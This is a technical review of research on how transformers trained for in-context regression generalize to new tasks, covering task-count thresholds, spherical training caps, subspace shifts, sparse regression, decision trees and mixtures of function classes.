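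These results show a gradual change. The threshold that the paper reports comes from a different comparison, in which Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and trained on two or four times as many prompts. With lists of up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, more training brought the model closer to the Bayes predictor for the list. This is the expected result, because that predictor has the lowest possible training loss. With lists of $2^{15}$ tasks or more, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression instead. Further training on the listed tasks then improved the model's performance on new tasks, while its training loss stayed above the lowest possible value.

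To test whether the transformer succeeds on new tasks because it can't store so many vectors precisely, the researchers replaced each listed vector in the Bayes predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on those tasks. The transformer still did better, so this simple kind of imprecision doesn't explain its success.

The threshold grew in proportion to the dimension, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. A smaller, 4-layer network had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate.

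By this measure, Garg's 10,000 vectors in 20 dimensions would fall below the threshold, yet that model did well on new tasks. The two results don't conflict, because a model below the threshold would get worse at new tasks only after enough further training, and Garg's model had only a quarter as many training prompts. It also trained on exact labels, for which nobody has measured the threshold.

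The same model can pass or fail a test on new tasks depending on when its training stopped. Raventós and colleagues found that when small networks were trained on fewer tasks than the threshold, their predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. The turning point came later with more training tasks. It scaled as about $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of training tasks, so doubling $M$ delayed it by about 40%. Above the threshold, the predictions had not moved away after 2 million steps.

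It is an open question whether Raventós's regression models would eventually specialise. Cagnetta (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analyses the same competition between general and specialised solutions in a topic model, where each document consists of words drawn independently from one of a fixed list of topics. In this theory, a model can find the general solution early in training, but it specialises only once it has seen more tokens than the data-generating process has parameters. Trained transformers matched this theory closely. If the same rule applied to regression, Raventós's models would have specialised long before the end of training, because their list of 32,768 vectors in 8 dimensions contains about 260,000 numbers and training supplied 2 billion labelled pairs. Either something else must be preventing the regression models from specialising, or specialising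 must take far more data in regression than in the topic model.

### How much of the task space training needs

In all these experiments, the listed tasks surround the new ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* instead leaves an entire region of tasks out of training. Its weight vectors have 10 dimensions and length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. Training tasks come from a cap, the set of points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed centre $v$. A cap of 90° covers half the sphere, and one of 180° covers all of it. The researchers trained twelve 10-layer transformers, one for each $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on tasks from narrow bands at an angle $\delta$ from $v$. Inputs were standard Gaussian throughout. The noiseless labels therefore have variance 1, and always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

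Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and got worse outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120° or more had low and nearly equal error at every test angle, including on tasks almost opposite the centre. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change occurred at about 135°. The training angles were 15° apart, so both thresholds are approximate and differ by only one step. A second run with new starting weights and new tasks gave similar results.

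On short prompts from their own cap, the models trained on small caps beat least squares because they could also use information about the cap's tasks learned in training. In a 45° cap, the average task is $0.76\,v$, and predicting with it removes 58% of the error without any examples. A 45° model does something similar early in training, when its loss is close to that of a model that receives only the part of each input along $v$. Later it learns to use the other directions too.

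The angle at which the change occurred hardly depended on the dimension or the depth of the network. It stayed near 120° even in 3 dimensions, and for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers. The threshold for the number of tasks, by contrast, rose with the dimension and, in small networks, with depth.

A fixed angle covers very different amounts of the sphere in different dimensions, however. The covered share is

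$$\frac{\int_0^{\phi} \sin^{d-2}\theta \, d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{d-2}\theta \, d\theta},$$

and in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere lies close to 90° from any chosen centre.

| Cap $\phi$ | Share of the sphere, 3 dimensions | Share of the sphere, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 63% | 78% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99.3% |

The paper correctly describes its models as learning from a subset of the task space, but in the main experiment that subset covers 94% of the space, and over 99% with noise. Training on a cap that covered 78% wasn't enough for the model to generalize outside it. On test tasks drawn at random from the whole sphere, a model that failed completely outside a 120° cap would still do well on average, so it is essential to test the bands separately.

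The result in 3 dimensions is stronger evidence of generalization because the training tasks leave out a quarter of the sphere. The distance to the nearest training task also seems to explain the change better than the share of the sphere covered. If the share determined the change, it would have come at a different angle in 3 dimensions, whereas the point opposite the centre of a 120° cap is 60° from the cap's edge in any dimension. The experiments don't explain why 60° should be the limit.

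### Why the Bayes predictor fails outside the cap

The Bayes predictor for a cap averages over the tasks in it, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. Every task in the cap has a component along $v$ of at least $\cos\phi$, so any average of them does too. For a 120° cap, the estimate can't go below $-0.5$ in that direction. A test task at 175° has a component of $-0.996$, and the squared error is therefore at least

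$$(0.996 - 0.5)^2 \approx 0.25,$$

however many examples the prompt contains. With many noisy examples, the average concentrates on the cap task closest to the truth. That task is 55° away and gives an error of $2 - 2\cos 55° \approx 0.85$. For a 90° cap the same calculation gives 1.8, far worse than always answering 0. (The paper places the estimate in the cap itself. Strictly, averaging vectors of length 1 gives a shorter vector inside the sphere, but the conclusion is the same.)

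The Bayes predictor has the lowest possible training loss, but a transformer that does well at 175° can't be using it. Such a transformer generalizes because it has not fully learned the Bayes predictor. Even models trained on caps of only 45°, which did not yet do well on the far side of the sphere, did somewhat better there than the Bayes predictor.

With exact labels, the departure is smaller than it sounds, because ten examples determine $w$. On prompts with at least ten examples, least squares makes no error on the training tasks, so it is also optimal. It is less accurate in training only on shorter prompts, where knowing the cap helps. For a task outside the cap, the Bayes formula gives no prediction once there are ten examples, because no training task fits them.

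For a 120° cap in 10 dimensions, that loss is tiny. The average task in the cap is $0.038\,v$, and using it improves the prediction made without examples by 0.14% of the label variance. For a 90° cap in 10 dimensions, the gain is 6.7%. The size of the gain does not by itself determine whether models specialize. In 3 dimensions, the gain from a 120° cap is 6.3%, about as much as from the 90° cap in 10 dimensions, yet models trained on it generalize.

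### Varying both measures together

The paper also varied the number of tasks and the size of the cap at the same time. Its 480 models cover 12 cap sizes and 10 list lengths, from 4 to 2,048 tasks, with four runs of each combination. A model counts as generalizing if its error is below 1% of the largest possible error. For tasks on the far side of the sphere, where the largest possible error is 4, the threshold is 0.04, or 4% of the label variance.

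Models trained on few tasks fitted those tasks and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Models trained on more tasks from a small cap solved new tasks inside it but not outside. Models trained on many tasks from a large cap solved new tasks both inside and outside it. The boundary of this last group runs diagonally across the map, so the outcome depends on both the number of tasks and the cap. Some models trained on few tasks from a large cap did badly even inside it, probably because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly over a larger area.

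This map shows that 2,048 tasks can be enough in 10 dimensions, while Raventós's main model needed over 16,000 in 8 dimensions. But the two results use different criteria. The map is based on a fixed error level after 7.4 million prompts with exact labels, while Raventós's threshold is based on the direction in which a model moves as it trains on more than 128 million prompts with noisy labels. Longer training might shift the boundary on the map, and 2,048 tasks may not be enough in other settings.

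### Tasks from one subspace or several

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, restrict the tasks in another way, which allows exact calculation. The inputs are standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, but the training weights come from an $r$-dimensional subspace. The test weights come from a second $r$-dimensional subspace, tilted by an angle $\theta$ against the first. For a single layer of linear attention with long prompts, the error tends to

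$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the label noise. The noiseless labels have variance $r$, so at 90° the model does no better than always answering 0. The trained layer projects its estimate onto the training subspace. It keeps the part of the test task that lies in this subspace and drops the rest.

The second model trains on two perpendicular subspaces, with each prompt's task coming entirely from one or the other. The tilted test subspaces lie between the two. Although the model never trains on tasks that mix them, its layer projects onto the space that both span together, and with long prompts the error falls to $\sigma^2$ at every angle. With $r = 5$ and no noise, the paper's theorem requires more than 99 examples in the prompt to guarantee an error below 10% of the label variance.

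GPT-2-type transformers with 6 layers behaved the same way in 20 dimensions with $r = 5$. Their error followed $r\sin^2\theta$ after training on one subspace and was nearly zero at every angle after training on two. Kwon and colleagues repeated the test with functions of one variable, built from three cosines. A transformer trained on multiples of a single cosine failed on mixtures of the three, but one trained on multiples of each cosine separately predicted the mixtures well. The results were the same when three Hermite polynomials replaced the cosines.

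Linear attention succeeds with two subspaces because its prediction is linear in $w$, so its training loss depends on the task distribution only through the matrix $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$. Two perpendicular subspaces used equally often give the same matrix, up to a factor, as a single Gaussian over the space they span. The layer can't distinguish these cases, and it can't first identify which subspace a task belongs to.

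On a task halfway between the subspaces, with a little label noise, the Bayes predictor for the training tasks fits the labels using one subspace or the other. Even if it averages the two fits equally, it misses at least a quarter of the signal. A deep transformer might well be able to do the same, but the GPT-2-type models didn't make this error, so here too they generalized by departing from the Bayes predictor.

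These experiments also help explain the failure that Hill, Eyre and Creager found on inputs from outside the training subspace. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* describes it as a failure on task vectors orthogonal to those in training, but the inputs are new too. When all training inputs lie in a subspace $A$, only the part of $w$ in $A$ affects the labels, so the training tasks effectively come from $A$ as well. On inputs from the perpendicular subspace, both the effective tasks and the inputs are new, so the test can't show which causes the error. In the 90° test by Kwon and colleagues, only the tasks are new and the transformer still fails, so unfamiliar tasks alone are enough to cause failure.

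### Is it enough for the training tasks to span the space?

Kwon and colleagues propose that transformers appear to generalize to new tasks because those tasks lie in the span of the training tasks. The span contains every weighted sum of the training weight vectors, with coefficients of any size or sign. For a single linear layer with long prompts, they prove that being in the span is enough for generalization in the cases they study. For deeper transformers, this is a hypothesis that results from the other experiments can test.

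A model doesn't necessarily generalize to all tasks just because its training tasks span the space. The tasks in even a 15° cap span all 10 dimensions, as those on the full sphere do, but not all twelve models generalized everywhere. Similarly, a list of 32 random Gaussian vectors spans 8 dimensions, yet Raventós's model trained on 32 tasks failed on new ones.

Perhaps the training tasks must use every direction often enough. Kwon's experiments support this weaker claim. To keep the mathematics well behaved, the training weights had a tiny variance of $10^{-5}$ in every direction outside the subspace. They therefore formally spanned all 20 dimensions, and least squares with 20 exact examples would have solved every test. But ignoring the extra directions raised the training loss by only 0.003% of the label variance, a twentieth of the error that Garg's standard model makes on ordinary prompts,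 so training did almost nothing to push the network to learn them.

A lemma in the workshop version by Kwon and colleagues can make the condition quantitative. It gives the error of a linear layer for any training and test weights at any prompt length, but it assumes that the training weights have mean zero, as does the measure of task misalignment by Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues. Training weights from a cap don't have mean zero, so the calculation below applies to a layer of the same form, a fixed matrix multiplied by the average of $x_i y_i$.

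For a 15° cap in 10 dimensions, with 50 examples in training and at test, such a layer has an error equal to 62% of the label variance on tasks perpendicular to $v$. On the task directly opposite $v$, its error is 5%, the same as at the centre of the cap. Reversing the sign of $w$ reverses all the labels and therefore the prediction, so the error at any angle $\delta$ from $v$ equals the error at $180° - \delta$.

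The contradiction is sharper for half a sphere, a 90° cap, which contains one vector from each opposite pair $w$ and $-w$. Both vectors give the same $ww^\top$, so the average of this matrix is the same as for the whole sphere, and a layer of this form would learn the same thing from either. But the transformers in the cap experiments performed worse outside the cap, even though their training tasks covered every direction equally and were restricted only in their sign along $v$.

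The next table compares the cases. Its two middle columns assume long prompts, and the Bayes predictor also assumes a little label noise.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | In the span? | Bayes predictor for the training tasks | Linear attention | Deep transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace | Perpendicular subspace | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two subspaces | Between them | Yes | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
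| 32 random vectors, 8 dimensions | New random vectors | Yes | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| 32,768 random vectors, 8 dimensions | New random vectors | Yes | Less accurate than ridge regression | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 90° cap | Opposite side of the sphere | Yes | Fails | Succeeds | Much worse than inside the cap |
| Cap of 120° or more | Opposite side of the sphere | Yes | Fails or loses accuracy | Succeeds | Succeeds |

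In these experiments, spanning seems necessary but not sufficient. It predicts how linear attention will behave, but deep transformers can also learn narrower rules that linear attention cannot represent. Whether they do depends on the number and spread of the training tasks.

The failures on small caps can be tested further without new training. Negating every label in a prompt turns a task at 175° into one at 5°, on which the model performs well. The test is to negate the labels, run the model and negate its output. Least squares gives the same prediction with or without these negations. A model that succeeds only with them has learned to handle the inputs, but its method depends on the sign of its training tasks.

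### A bound on the cost of a task shift

Some theory includes the overlap between training and test tasks explicitly. Xia, He and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification*, study transformers that train on simulated data tables and then predict on new tables in context. Their theorem covers smooth regression functions with bounded inputs and labels, and includes ordinary regression as the case where every example has equal weight. It assumes that no kind of task is more than $\kappa$ times as likely at test as in training:

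$$\frac{d\Pi^{\text{eval}}}{d\Pi^{\text{train}}} \le \kappa .$$

The bound adds up the error from having few examples, from limited depth, from a finite number of training tasks and queries, and from imperfect optimization. All of these are multiplied by $\kappa$, and the task shift enters nowhere else. The reason takes one line. If $g$ is the model's average excess error on a task, which can't be negative, then

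$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\frac{d\Pi^{\text{eval}}}{d\Pi^{\text{train}}}\, g\Big] \le \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[g].$$

The number of training tasks affects the training error, and the region they cover affects $\kappa$. A model trained on the whole sphere and tested on one half has $\kappa = 2$, so its test error is at most twice its training error.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so it weakens quickly as the test region shrinks. In 10 dimensions, the tasks within 5° of a given point make up about 4 in 100 billion of the sphere. For a model trained on the whole sphere and tested only in that region, $\kappa$ is about 27 billion. The cap experiments include almost exactly this test, and the model trained on the full sphere passed it, although its 7.4 million training prompts almost certainly included no task from that region. Least squares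 is equally accurate in every direction, so a model that behaves like it should do no worse there.

If the training distribution gives some test tasks no probability, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the bound doesn't apply. It therefore doesn't cover tasks outside a 120° training cap or between two training subspaces, where transformers did well, or tasks outside a 15° cap, where they failed.

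## Testing sparse regression and decision trees

Garg and colleagues also trained separate models on two classes with more structure: linear functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, and decision trees. The transformers roughly matched or outperformed the specialised algorithms on both. But the paper reports tests of these models only on prompts like those in training, so its claim of robustness to distribution shift applies only to ordinary linear regression.

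### Sparse linear functions

To make a sparse function, Garg and colleagues draw a weight vector from the standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions and set all but 3 randomly chosen weights to 0. Least squares can't make use of this. The usual method that can is Lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

$$\hat w_{\text{Lasso}} = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{2k}\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

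Unlike the ridge penalty, the lasso penalty sets many weights to exactly 0. There is no general formula for the solution, so programs approach it in many small steps, while the transformer has only a single pass. The table gives errors as a share of the label variance. The columns for least squares and exhaustive search are calculated.

| Examples | Least squares | Lasso | Transformer | Exhaustive search |
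|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |

The transformer exploits the sparsity. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) supports this by examining the weights implied by a similar model's predictions. With more than 10 examples, these weights show which inputs matter.

The last column shows that a model can do as well as Lasso without being nearly optimal. Exhaustive search fits the labels with each of the 1,140 possible sets of three inputs. Every set fits three examples exactly, but almost surely only the right one fits four. A wrong set $T$ leaves out at least one input that matters. The contribution of the omitted inputs to the four labels is a random Gaussian vector, independent of the inputs in $T$. The labels that $T$ can fit form a three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space, and the omitted contribution lies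 in that subspace with probability zero. Four noiseless examples therefore almost surely determine the function, and a computer can find it almost instantly.

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) calls Lasso statistically optimal for this kind of data. Lasso is optimal in the sense that, with noisy labels and many examples, its error shrinks about as fast as any method's can. This doesn't imply that Lasso is the best method for five exact labels.

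Four examples may be too few for a network with limited precision to identify the right set of inputs. If the three weights all have size 1, the labels are typically around 1.7, and the best wrong set usually fits all four of them to within about 0.001, so even a small calculation error could make it look like the right one. With 10 examples, the best wrong set misses the labels by about 1 (the square root of the summed squared errors), and even an imprecise search would identify the right inputs. Limited precision therefore doesn't explain why the transformer still has an error of 0.09 at that point.

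From 20 examples onwards, least squares is exact, so sparsity isn't needed. Lasso is also the wrong baseline there because its remaining error comes almost entirely from its own penalty. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports errors at 40 examples of 0.0017 for a standard transformer, 0.00013 for Lasso and about $10^{-13}$ for least squares. With Lasso's penalty set to $\alpha = 0.01$, the shrinkage of the three correct weights alone would give an error of about 0.00014. Garg and colleagues used the same penalty because it gave the lowest error at 10 examples.

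### Methods the network might be using

A transformer can in principle run Lasso. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs one in which each layer performs roughly one step of an iterative solver. To get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest Lasso loss, the theorem requires about $\beta B^2/\epsilon$ layers, where $\beta$ bounds the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/k$ and $B$ is at least twice the length of the solution. For 10 examples of the standard sparse problem and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 7,000 layers. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it is consistent with 12-layer transformers doing well but can't explain their performance.

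Even this hand-built Lasso is guaranteed to work only for inputs that stay within the bound $\beta$, which is fixed when the network is built, much like the step size in gradient descent. So a model trained on sparse regression that fails on rescaled inputs may still have learned some version of Lasso.

*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that trained transformers use a faster method than the standard iterative solvers for Lasso. The paper proves that a transformer can run a solver tuned to its training problems, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. In experiments with 3 non-zero weights out of 20 and 10 examples, two 12-layer transformers beat the standard solvers when those were stopped after 12 steps. This doesn't show that the transformers beat the Lasso solution itself,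 because the solvers could have come closer to it with more steps.

The same paper also tests older learned solvers, which aren't transformers and depend on the inputs they were trained on. They train on many sparse vectors but always with the same matrix $X$, which here means the same ten example inputs in every problem. They did about as well as the smaller transformer on those inputs, but on new random inputs they did worse than every other method in the comparison, including the untrained solvers. The transformers had trained on new inputs in every prompt, so new inputs were not a distribution shift for them.

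The transformers do learn other regularities in their training data. In a second experiment, the non-zero weights always fell among the first 10 inputs, both in training and at test. The transformers' errors dropped sharply, while most of the other methods barely improved. A version of the tuned solver restricted to the first 10 inputs reached an error of about 0.07, roughly a tenth of its error without that restriction and close to the smaller transformer's. Here too, the published experiments don't change the distribution between training and test. The natural next test is to put the non-zero weights among the last 10 inputs instead. Lasso would be exactly as accurate as before, but a network that had learned to ignore those inputs would do no better than always answering 0.

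Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, propose a more specific mechanism. They trained transformers on noisy problems with 4 non-zero weights out of 16, then disabled the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) one at a time. The heads in the first layer mattered about equally, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the rest. They then kept all the heads in the first layer but only the most important one in each later layer, and trained the pruned model further. It performed almost as well as the original.

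Their explanation is that the first layer estimates how strongly each input correlates with the labels and gives more weight to the inputs that seem to matter, and the later layers then run something like gradient descent. The pruning results fit this account but also fit others. If the account is right, weighting the inputs one by one should stop helping when the test functions depend on more than a few of them.

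### Changing the number of non-zero weights

Yadlowsky and colleagues did run a shift of this kind. They trained one model on functions with 2 non-zero weights out of 20 and another on dense functions, where all 20 are non-zero, using the same architecture as Garg and colleagues. Each model did well on its own class and poorly on the other. They also swept the number of non-zero weights over the whole range, with 16 examples per prompt. (A model trained on both classes did about as well on each as the specialised models.)

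With 16 examples, least squares has an error of 0.20 however many weights are non-zero, because random inputs reveal the same share of any weight vector on average. A model trained on dense linear functions that has an error of about 0.20 on sparse ones is therefore doing as well as least squares. It doesn't exploit sparsity, but its training never rewarded that, so I'd hesitate to call this a failure to generalize.

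The sparse model's performance on dense functions is more informative. With 16 examples, a method like Lasso would be somewhat less accurate than least squares. Lasso theory gives an error of about 0.31 for large problems with the same ratio of examples to unknowns. A predictor that can use only two inputs would have an error of at least about 0.6, because the two largest of 20 Gaussian weights carry only about 40% of the signal. An error near 0.3 would therefore point to a general sparse method, and one above 0.6 to a model limited to two inputs. Testing a small change, such as going from 2 to 3 non-zero weights, wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it adds only about 6% of the label variance to the two-input predictor's error.

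The dense test may also change more than the sparsity. If every non-zero weight is a standard Gaussian, as in the original set-up, going from 2 to 20 of them makes the labels about three times as large. One can avoid this by rotating the inputs. Take ordinary sparse prompts, apply the same random rotation to every input in a prompt, and leave the labels alone. Rotated Gaussian inputs are still standard Gaussian inputs, and the labels keep their size. Only the weight vector changes, from 3 non-zero weights to 20 small ones. For Garg's sparse model, the expected errors are roughly these:

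| Method | Original, 10 examples | Rotated, 10 examples | Rotated, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lasso, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.08 | 0.7 | below 0.01 |
| Best set of three inputs | 0 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |

The 40-example column matters most because any method that works for linear functions in general gets these prompts right, whether or not the function is sparse. A large error there means that the model can handle only functions with few non-zero weights.

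Yang and colleagues compared models on functions with 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 non-zero weights. It isn't clear from their description whether they tested one model at all five levels or trained a separate model for each, so this may not be a test of distribution shift. The tests in their paper that clearly involve a shift use models trained on dense functions.

Bai and colleagues studied a related choice, the right penalty for ordinary linear regression with noisy labels. They trained one transformer on label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, another on 0.5, and a third on a mixture of the two. Each single-noise model was near-optimal at its own noise level and worse at the other. The mixture-trained model came close to the best ridge regression at both levels, and with 20 examples it did better overall than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. It must be inferring something about the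 noise from the prompt. The paper shows two ways a transformer could do this. It could run several methods on part of the examples and keep the one that best predicts the rest, or it could first test the data and choose a method based on the result.

However, both noise levels were in training, so the third model may only be detecting which of the two is present, rather than estimating the noise. Testing it at a level of 0.25 or 1 would distinguish these explanations. A model that estimates the noise would choose a new penalty, while one that switches between two stored penalties could only use one of them or a blend.

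### Decision trees

A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. In the trees Garg and colleagues use, each test checks whether one input coordinate is positive. After four tests, the input reaches one of 16 leaves, whose value is the label. The researchers choose the coordinates to test at random, with repeats allowed, and draw the leaf values from a standard Gaussian.

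They compared the transformer with two standard methods. Greedy learning builds a tree from the top, always choosing the split that most reduces the variance of the labels within the two resulting groups. XGBoost, a widely used program, adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. With 100 examples, the errors were:

| Method | Given the inputs | Given only their signs |
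|---|---|---|
| Greedy learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |

The second column is the fairer comparison. In training, the transformer could learn that every threshold is 0, whereas the standard methods have to find the thresholds from the examples. Giving these methods only the signs removes most of that disadvantage, and the transformer still performs much better.

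Greedy learning is poorly suited to these trees. The first split in a random tree explains only about 6% of the label variance on average, and less than 3% in about half of all trees. With 100 examples, the irrelevant coordinate that best fits the labels by chance will also seem to explain about 3%. So greedy learning often picks the wrong coordinate for the first split, which makes the splits below it worse.

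A method given the coordinates the tree uses and their positions in the tree would make errors only on queries that reach a leaf with no examples. With 100 examples, this happens at most 0.16% of the time, which would give an error of no more than 0.0016. The lowest achievable error is higher because the structure has to be inferred, but the labels provide a lot of information about it. They contain no noise, and two leaves almost never have the same value, so two examples with the same label almost certainly come from the same leaf. One can therefore group the examples by label and look for the coordinates whose signs agree within each group. Greedy learning and XGBoost make no special use of this.

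The transformer may well have learned this shortcut, since nothing in training discourages it. A simple check would be to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the labels. The noise variance would be only 1% of the label variance, so it should hardly affect greedy learning, but it would remove the exact matches. If the transformer's error rose sharply, its advantage would depend on the exact matches in noiseless data.

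### Shifts for decision trees

Yang and colleagues also trained on these trees, but neither they nor Garg and colleagues report testing their tree models under distribution shift. Trees allow some unusually clean shift tests, because many changes to the inputs leave every label unchanged.

The simplest change is to multiply all inputs by 3. No coordinate changes sign, so every example and query keeps its label. Unlike in linear regression, the model's predictions before and after the change can therefore be compared directly, and any difference is due to the size of the inputs. Greedy learning gives the same answer at every scale. Another version replaces each coordinate with $+1$ or $-1$ according to its sign. Every input then has a squared length of exactly 20, the training average, so this changes the shape of the input distribution without making any input unusually long or short.

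Moving the thresholds tests the opposite ability. Suppose every question becomes whether a coordinate exceeds $t$ instead of 0. The inputs are the same as in training, and methods that search for their own thresholds should do about as well as before. A model that has learned to read only signs can no longer tell which way an input goes when the coordinate lies between 0 and $t$. Even if it knew the tree and all its leaf values, its error would be at least roughly the following, assuming that no path through the tree repeats a coordinate:

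| Threshold | Lowest error from signs alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a predictor that ignores the change could have an error of 0.66, close to XGBoost's 0.62 on the original trees. Someone who compared the transformer only with XGBoost might therefore conclude that the transformer had handled the change. A second transformer, trained on trees with varied thresholds, would be a much better baseline.

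Depth is harder to test fairly because changing it also changes how much can be learned from the examples. Even when the tree's structure is known, 100 examples give an error of about 0.04 at depth 5 and 0.21 at depth 6, because more leaves have no examples. Shallower trees avoid this problem but aren't really new, since a depth-4 tree is already effectively shallower along any path that repeats a test or tests a coordinate the warm-up has set to 0. Trees of depth 5 are therefore the more useful test, with the number of examples raised to about 200 so that each leaf gets as many as in training.

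## Testing function classes absent from training

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on their third class, small neural networks, and then tested it on linear functions. With enough examples, it predicted those well too.

The training functions were two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \alpha_i \max(0, w_i^\top x),$$

where ReLU is the function $\max(0,z)$. The inputs had 20 dimensions, and each prompt used a new network, with every $w_i$ from a standard Gaussian and every $\alpha_i$ from a Gaussian of variance 2/100. With 100 examples, the transformer's normalized error on new networks was 0.17. Fitting a network of the same architecture to the examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, gave the same error. The next table shows the errors on linear functions. The last column is a calculation.

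| Examples | Transformer trained on ReLU networks | ReLU network fitted to the examples | Least squares | Ridge regression, $\lambda = 7.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.01 |

### What ReLU networks and linear functions have in common

Linear functions are less new to this model than they seem. Since $\max(0,z) = \frac12 z + \frac12 |z|$, every training function splits into two parts:

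$$f(x) = \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i w_i\Big)^{\!\top} x \;+\; \tfrac12 \sum_i \alpha_i\, |w_i^\top x| .$$

The first part is linear and on average accounts for half of the mean squared label. The second part is mostly a constant offset, which accounts for another 32%, and curvature accounts for the remaining 18%. Every training prompt therefore contained a linear regression problem with random weights, plus an offset and some curvature. The linear test functions have no offset or curvature, and their linear part is about 1.4 times as large as in training, so the labels keep their usual size.

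The training class includes linear functions, because $w^\top x = \max(0, w^\top x) - \max(0, -w^\top x)$ needs only two hidden units. But a network with 100 randomly drawn hidden units is almost never close to linear.

The ridge column shows the errors to expect if the transformer treats linear functions as networks. To estimate the linear part of a network's labels, a method has to treat the curvature roughly as noise. This noise has a variance of 3.6 and the linear weights have a variance of about 1/2, so the rule $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives a penalty of 7.3. On exact linear functions, ridge regression with this penalty has errors close to the transformer's at all three prompt lengths. The transformer could therefore get these results without having learned anything specific to linear functions.

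Yadlowsky and colleagues ran a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion. They say that generalization suffers outside the training distribution, although they note that the error falls with more examples. Both conclusions fit the results, because the model does learn from linear examples but needs far more than 20.

### Selecting a class seen in training

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one seen in training. The same distinction applies to function classes. A model trained on several classes may be able to use the examples in its prompt to select the right one, but be unable to learn a class absent from training.

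Yadlowsky and colleagues studied selection by mixing two classes in training. For each prompt, they picked class A with probability $w$ and class B otherwise, then drew a function from that class. They mixed sparse with dense linear functions, dense linear functions with ReLU networks, and, for one-dimensional inputs, linear functions with cosines. They scaled the classes to give labels of the same variance, so the size of the labels doesn't reveal the class. They trained each model on about a billion prompts.

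The model needed hardly more examples than one trained on a single class, unless that class was nearly absent from the mixture, and the small gap closed quickly as the prompt got longer. Selecting sparse functions took a larger network than selecting dense ones. A model with 1.2 million parameters did about as well as one with 9.5 million on dense functions, but clearly worse on sparse ones. *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* (Tripuraneni, Doshi and Yadlowsky, 2023) shows, in a simplified model of such mixtures, that telling the model which family a task comes from can reduce the performance lost to selection.

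With 16 examples, the model trained on sparse and dense functions predicted almost the same labels as the sparse-only model when functions were very sparse, and almost the same as the dense-only model when they were very dense. With about 4 non-zero weights out of 20, its predictions lay between those of the two models. The exact Bayes predictor would give the sparse class no weight here, because a function with 2 non-zero weights almost surely can't fit 16 exact labels from a function with 4. The network seems to allow some misfit, as if the labels were noisy.

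### Combinations and rare frequencies

The blended predictions suggest that the model might also be able to combine classes. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this with one-dimensional functions, where one can plot the predictions. They trained a model on both lines and cosines of the form $\beta\cos(2\pi\omega x)$, with a new amplitude $\beta$ and frequency $\omega$ for each prompt, and it predicted either kind well. They then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine.

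The predictions were reasonable when one part of the function dominated, but when both parts contributed substantially, they became erratic in ways the examples didn't justify. Models trained only on lines or only on cosines also failed, although the line-only model came close to the line of best fit. The evidence is plotted predictions for individual prompts, without average errors, so it shows that the failure happens but not how large it is on average.

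The examples contain enough information to solve this problem. The sum has three unknowns: a slope, an amplitude and a frequency. A program could try many frequencies, fit the slope and amplitude by least squares for each, and keep the best fit. In training, however, every prompt came from one class or the other, so the training loss never rewarded such a method.

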